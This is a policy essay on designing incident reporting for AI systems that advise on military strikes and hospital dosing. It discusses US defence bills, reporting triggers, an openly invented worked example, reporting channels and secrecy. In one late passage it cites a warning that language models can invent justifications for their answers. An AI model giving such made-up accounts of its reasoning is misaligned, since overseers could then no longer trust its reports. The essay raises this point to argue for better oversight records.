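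A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, would require reports to the department about risky behaviour by AI models. The text on GovInfo lists capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons, automated research and unauthorised autonomous action, along with other behaviour that poses a significant risk to national security or to the department's operations, personnel or systems. Such behaviour would be reportable when it "was not previously disclosed to the Department".

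That condition makes sense for a dangerous capability that nobody knew about, but it works less well for advice. If a supplier had already told the department that its model misidentifies 3% of buildings, the warehouse could be one of the 3%, and the supplier could argue that it had disclosed the behaviour long before the strike. European device law has much the same problem with a model that performs as expected. S. 4656 has a catch-all for any incident on which the secretary decides that timely notice is necessary. The secretary could use it to ask for reports about bad recommendations, but would first have to know that they were a problem.

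### The case for and against

Supporters want Congress to set the limits instead of leaving them to the department. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues that the defence bill should include strong guardrails so that the department develops military AI safely, ethically and lawfully. Wiley, in an analysis for industry, notes that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents and that the proposed one could become a model for other agencies.

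The strongest practical argument for section 1501 is that several commands may be using the same model. An official who received reports from all of them would have a good chance of spotting a shared error, such as the water tanks mistaken for fuel tanks, and warning other users.

The main criticism is of the definitions, which Wiley calls "incredibly broad". Wiley points out that they reach beyond cyber incidents to other harms that the draft does not define. It expects new compliance burdens and suggests that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if every weakness could lead to a report.

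This objection is convincing for development and testing. Tests are meant to find weaknesses, and a team that finds thirty in a week should not have to report each one promptly to a central office. The objection is much less convincing for systems already in use, where a dangerous recommendation has got past the tests. Congress could answer most of the objection by requiring prompt reports from operations and periodic summaries from developers.

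The official could still receive too many reports to handle. Each one has to reach the official before they can decide that a local response is enough, and the draft does not specify how many staff the official would have. The department's Responsible AI Division, an obvious candidate for the work, is already short of staff. If a targeting system made 1,000 recommendations a day and 1% were dangerously wrong, that system alone would generate about 3,650 reports a year under a strict near-miss rule.

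Wiley also warns contractors that the protection for good-faith reports may be weaker than they hope. A company could not lose a contract just for reporting a fault, but the department might still cancel the contract because of the fault itself. That may discourage some companies from reporting. However, stronger protection could oblige the department to keep buying a product it knew was unsafe. Stronger protection is easier to justify for an individual analyst, who has no contract to defend and may be the only person who knows how little checking took place.

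Some officers would probably add that a bad strike can already lead to a mishap report, a law-of-war report and a civilian-harm assessment, and that a fourth report would take time without adding much. Putting a question about machine advice on the existing forms would take less work and would help with strikes that cause harm, but those forms would still not cover the strike that the lawyer stopped.

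### What is in the compromise?

By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate still had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The compromise text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed on 8 December.

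The negotiated bill's title on research and testing keeps a House pilot programme on automated tools for securing the data that AI systems use. That title omits another House pilot, which would have tested technology for establishing which person had authorised a consequential action. A record of that authorisation could have shown who approved the strike on the warehouse. The negotiators may have dropped the pilot or moved it elsewhere in the bill.

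The House had placed the incident programme and the weapons-policy update in a later title, on cyberspace, so the research title does not show whether they survived the negotiations. It is unconfirmed whether they or the near-miss wording did. Even if the negotiators left them out, the joint statement accompanying a compromise sometimes directs the department to study a rejected proposal or brief Congress on it.

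## What should trigger a report, and who should make it?

No single reporting trigger works well for machine advice. A duty to report harm misses nearly all wrong recommendations because most hurt nobody. Automatic logs record many more of them, but mix them with a larger number of harmless disagreements between person and machine. A sensible system would combine a narrow legal duty to report with logs and voluntary reports.

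The right mix depends partly on what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which reviews nine safety-critical industries, separates two goals: learning how to prevent accidents and holding someone responsible for them. Few systems achieve both, because the goals often require opposite designs. For example, people are less likely to voluntarily report their mistakes to an agency that can fine them.

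### Five possible triggers

Most legal duties to report use harm as the trigger. Deaths and serious injuries are hard to hide, so an authority has some chance of finding out who failed to report them, and they are rare enough to investigate properly. When an AI system only gives advice, though, someone must connect the injury to a recommendation the system may have made weeks earlier. Harm is also an unusual outcome of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

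A malfunction is easier for engineers to recognise, and they can report it before anyone gets hurt. In the dosing case, though, this trigger would catch only the failed laboratory link. Suppliers could also dispute whether a malfunction had occurred. When NHTSA's rules on defect documents were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed or that the problems affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the problems NHTSA had identified. An AI supplier could argue that a wrong answer was within the system's documented error rate and therefore not a malfunction.

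Regulators can also list kinds of advice and require a report whenever a system gives such advice, right or wrong, as Europe does with resolution advisories. For a dosing system, the list might include any dose above the usual maximum. For a targeting system, it might include any recommendation to strike a building near a school. Nobody has to notice a mistake for a report to be made, which is a great advantage when misled users feel confident. But most of the reports will concern good advice, and the list can include only dangers that regulators foresaw. The list also cannot cover omission errors in which the system gives no advice.

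A near-miss trigger covers only errors that somebody noticed in time to prevent harm. By one estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, and the person who caught the error can usually explain how they caught it. A law can require these reports, as the House's May draft would, but enforcement is difficult because there is no injured patient whose case would reveal a missing report. Most existing near-miss systems are voluntary, and safety researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

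Automatic capture records each recommendation and what the user did with it, so it does not depend on anyone deciding to report. Software then flags overrides, in which the user rejects the advice, and later-corrected acceptances, as when a physician orders the recommended dose and lowers it an hour later. Neither proves that the machine was wrong, since the user may have rejected good advice or the patient's condition may have changed. The software does not flag errors that users accept and never correct.

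Dixon and Frase recommend exploring this kind of recording for AI, by analogy with flight recorders. They suggest that it could preserve a snapshot of the model's technical data at the time of an incident, and say it should supplement other reports, not replace them. A study cited by Sidhu and colleagues supports keeping those other reports, since people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents it examined in generative AI cloud services. Those incidents were failures of an online service, and monitors might be worse at detecting bad advice.

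Logging creates problems beyond storage. Sidhu and colleagues warn that staff who receive too many alerts may stop responding to them properly, and that logs detailed enough to reconstruct an incident may expose private information. Logging could also change the behaviour it records. For example, a nurse who knows that managers count overrides might accept doubtful advice to keep the number down.

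### Ten thousand recommendations

Suppose a group of hospitals receives 10,000 recommendations from the dosing system in a year, and 200 of them are wrong enough to endanger a patient. Staff catch 120 of the 200 and accept the other 80, four of which cause visible harm. These figures are all invented.

Comparing all five triggers takes some further assumptions:

- The failed laboratory link caused 20 of the 200 errors, and the working model caused the rest.
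- The list of reportable advice covers doses above the usual maximum. The system recommended 500 of these, and 30 were wrong.
- Staff also rejected 480 good recommendations, so the log shows 600 overrides.
- Staff accepted and later reversed 100 recommendations, of which 30 were wrong. None of the 30 caused harm.

| Trigger | Reports or flagged records | Wrong recommendations they surface, out of 200 | If inquiries name the machine in only half the harmful cases |
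|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Malfunction | 1 | Up to 20 | Up to 20 |
| Listed type of advice | 500 | 30 | 30 |
| Near miss, if staff report every catch | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Near miss, if staff report half | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Automatic logs | 700 | 150 | 150 |

Under the harm trigger, the authority learns of 2% of the wrong recommendations, or 1% if inquiries identify the software's role in only half the harmful cases. It might still receive all four injury reports, but two would describe ordinary prescribing errors without mentioning the software. The other triggers do not depend on an inquiry, so their results stay the same. The loss is still serious, because regulators most often act in response to injuries, and the software would appear to have contributed to half as many as it did.

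If the malfunction report states only that an engineer repaired the link, it won't reveal any of the 20 errors. To find them, someone has to check every recommendation the system made while the link was down.

If a pharmacist took five minutes over each record, reviewing the logs would take about 58 hours and find 150 errors. Reviewing the listed doses would take about 42 hours and find 30. Reviewing the logs finds more errors per hour here, but that depends on how sceptical the staff are. If they overrode less of the wrong advice, the log review would find fewer errors and more patients would be at risk.

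Together, the harm trigger and the logs would surface 154 of the 200 errors, or 152 if investigators named the machine in only half the harmful cases. Staff accepted the other 46, never corrected them and saw no harm. Some might appear on the list or come from the failed link, but checking a random sample of accepted recommendations is the surest way to learn about the rest. A pharmacist who checked 500 of the 9,400 accepted recommendations could expect to find about four wrong ones, though chance could easily make it two or seven. The estimate would be rough, but it would give the hospitals some idea of how often staff follow wrong advice, which neither ASRS nor the FDA's device database can provide.

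### Three channels

Dixon and Frase proposed their three channels (mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting) in a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In the dosing example, the hospitals would have to report the four injuries, and the pharmacists could voluntarily report the errors they caught. A patient's family could report an injury that the hospital had blamed on the illness. Under their proposal, a single authority would set minimum requirements that other agencies could adapt, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents.

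In a 2025 follow-up, CSET said a mandatory report should include the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, who was affected, and the circumstances. The circumstances could include what the system recommended and how the user responded, but the person filing the report might leave these out unless the form has a field for them.

Dixon and Frase support a legal duty to report with figures from New York, where hospitals reported 11,028 adverse events to the state's mandatory system between 1998 and 2003. A national voluntary scheme received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The voluntary scheme covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, so its narrower definition probably explains part of the gap. The state used the mandatory reports to write new procedures against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of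 the body, and such cases fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers that small, some of the fall could be due to chance.

Citizen reporting can reveal events that organisations would prefer to keep quiet, but it rarely explains them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's press reports generally lack the technical detail developers would need to avoid repeating a mistake. Its editors began recording official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and only 5.8% of new incidents since then have had one. Knowing who built and operated a system did not make accountability more likely. The database is not a representative sample, but it suggests that publicity alone will seldom produce an explanation.

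### Should the developer or the user report?

Developers are well placed to report incidents because they can see the same error in many hospitals or units, while each user may see it only once. They also have the test results, know which version was running and can correct the model. An authority can supervise a few developers more easily than thousands of users. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which deals with threats to national security, gives developers the main role. They would define in advance which events count as incidents and notify a government agency when one occurs.

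The user knows what happened after the system gave its advice. A developer's logs might show that a physician accepted a dose, but not that the patient bled into the brain that night, and the developer of a military system may not even have access to the logs. People also tend to report problems to whoever is closest. In a European Commission poll cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A reporting system that relied on users to contact the government directly would probably miss many incidents.

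The user and the developer also each have a reason to blame the other, so it makes sense to require both to report. The user would describe the event and its outcome, and the developer would add the AI system's version and configuration and any similar cases elsewhere.

The FAA's records of aircraft striking birds and other wildlife show that overlapping reports are useful. One study estimated that those records included 91% of collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that came from other sources.

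Users will report only if the form is manageable. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose would help, because reporters can mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown and add details later. A ward nurse could describe what happened and leave questions about the model's architecture to the developer. The template includes a question about how people were using the system and lists "user behaviour" among the possible causes, but it has no separate question about whether someone followed a recommendation.

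CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that each military unit have a responsible-AI officer to document both system flaws and user mistakes, as safety officers already do for mishaps. An analyst could then tell a colleague about a bad recommendation from the system instead of filing a form in the middle of an operation. But this officer may answer to the commander who approved the resulting strike, so the analyst should also have a way to report outside the unit.

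### Confidentiality and public accountability

Confidentiality encourages people to share information they would otherwise withhold. Research cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* identifies fear of reprisal as a main reason people do not report. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court. Companies that expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer records, which leaves investigators with less to examine.

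Confidentiality alone does not guarantee reports. NASA also runs a scheme for American railways, modelled on ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. ASRS had an advantage because the FAA involved the aviation industry early in its design. The FAA runs other voluntary programmes in partnership with unions, but unions barely exist in the AI industry.

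The case for openness is strongest when civilians die. A confidential report might help an army correct its software, but the relatives of a civilian killed in an airstrike would learn nothing from it. Unlike a company's customers, they cannot choose another supplier, and they may have no realistic prospect of suing. Without some public record, they cannot tell whether the army learned anything. Openness may also improve behaviour. In the United States, requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly by discouraging careless practices. The effect might be weaker for an army, which does not face the same penalties.

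These aims conflict less than they seem to, because the family does not need the analyst's name or private account. A public summary could give the date and place, the number of deaths, whether software recommended the target, what checks followed and what the army changed. The analyst's statement could stay confidential. In a small targeting cell, even a summary might identify the analyst to colleagues, so the army might have to leave out the unit's name. Evidence of a crime would still require a separate legal investigation.

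Who receives the reports also matters, because regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might reflect badly on them. Armed forces have a stronger reason to avoid asking, since they use the system, cause the harm and investigate it. The independent agency that Dixon and Frase propose would reduce this conflict of interest, but only if it had access to classified records.

### Too many reports

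*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an American army headquarters where 20 people using the Maven Smart System did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. By 2025, Maven had 20,000 active users. If each reported one doubtful recommendation a week, the military would receive just over a million reports a year, more than eight times as many as NASA receives about aviation. Many would concern trivial errors, and the few important ones would be easy to overlook. Writing reports would also take time that analysts could spend checking targets.

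That is a good reason not to require a report of every error. A rule could still require reports of recommendations that could have killed someone and leave the rest to the logs. Local staff could deal with minor problems and pass on only those that other units might share.

Grouping similar reports would help too. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeated failures of the same kind should count as one incident or many. If 400 analysts report that a model mistakes water tanks for fuel tanks, a central office could open one case and record 400 occurrences, so that it investigates the problem once but still knows how common it is. Sidhu and colleagues add that filters must not hide severe alerts or new kinds of problem.

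A threshold can also exclude too much. Some American states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, so companies did not report it even when the thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. For advisory systems, the equivalent would be an exemption for events in which a person made the final decision. It would reduce the number of reports considerably but exclude almost every case of bad advice.

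### How much can stay secret?

Reports of a targeting model's mistakes would help an enemy hide from it, and if they were all kept in one place, a single theft could expose every known weakness. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that sharing security weaknesses carries risks, while sharing safety hazards is essential for learning. The same flaw in a targeting system can be both a security weakness and a safety hazard.

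CSET nevertheless recommends a central collection of reports that military operators and researchers can search, and asks commanders to consider publishing some of them, which could prevent similar harm in other armed forces or in civilian life. CSET also suggests that if reporting became normal, countries could communicate more clearly about AI failures that another country might mistake for aggression.

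Giving different readers different amounts of detail can reduce the risk. Investigators and the engineers responsible for the model need the full record. Other units that use the model need a prompt warning, even if it leaves out where the error occurred. The army could tell the public the number of incidents, the deaths and the corrective action, but withhold technical details until engineers have fixed the flaw. Some flaws may be impossible to fix, and their details might have to stay secret for as long as the system is in service. The army could still acknowledge that bad advice contributed to a death.

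### Are the existing military channels enough?

Many officers could reasonably say they already have enough ways to report a bad strike. A commander who learns of a faulty recommendation can stop using the system within minutes, while a central office might take weeks to respond. Another channel could also scatter the information further. In American cybersecurity, for example, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other, and this makes the data difficult to combine.

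These are good arguments against a separate form for each purpose, but there would still be no record of what the machine recommended and no warning to other units that use the same model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would require logs, including a readable record of the model's reasoning. That record may be of limited use because, as CSET warns, language models can invent justifications for their answers. What appeared on the screen and what the analyst did next are more dependable evidence.

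The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids duplication by taking reports of events such as pollution and railway accidents at a single contact point and passing them to the agencies responsible. If the military added a question about machine advice to its existing forms, it could similarly send a copy of each relevant report to one office, and an officer would still file only once.

A cancelled strike may not require anyone to fill in a form, so it would still need a new duty to report, or at least a voluntary reporting channel and a log that flags the cancelled target.
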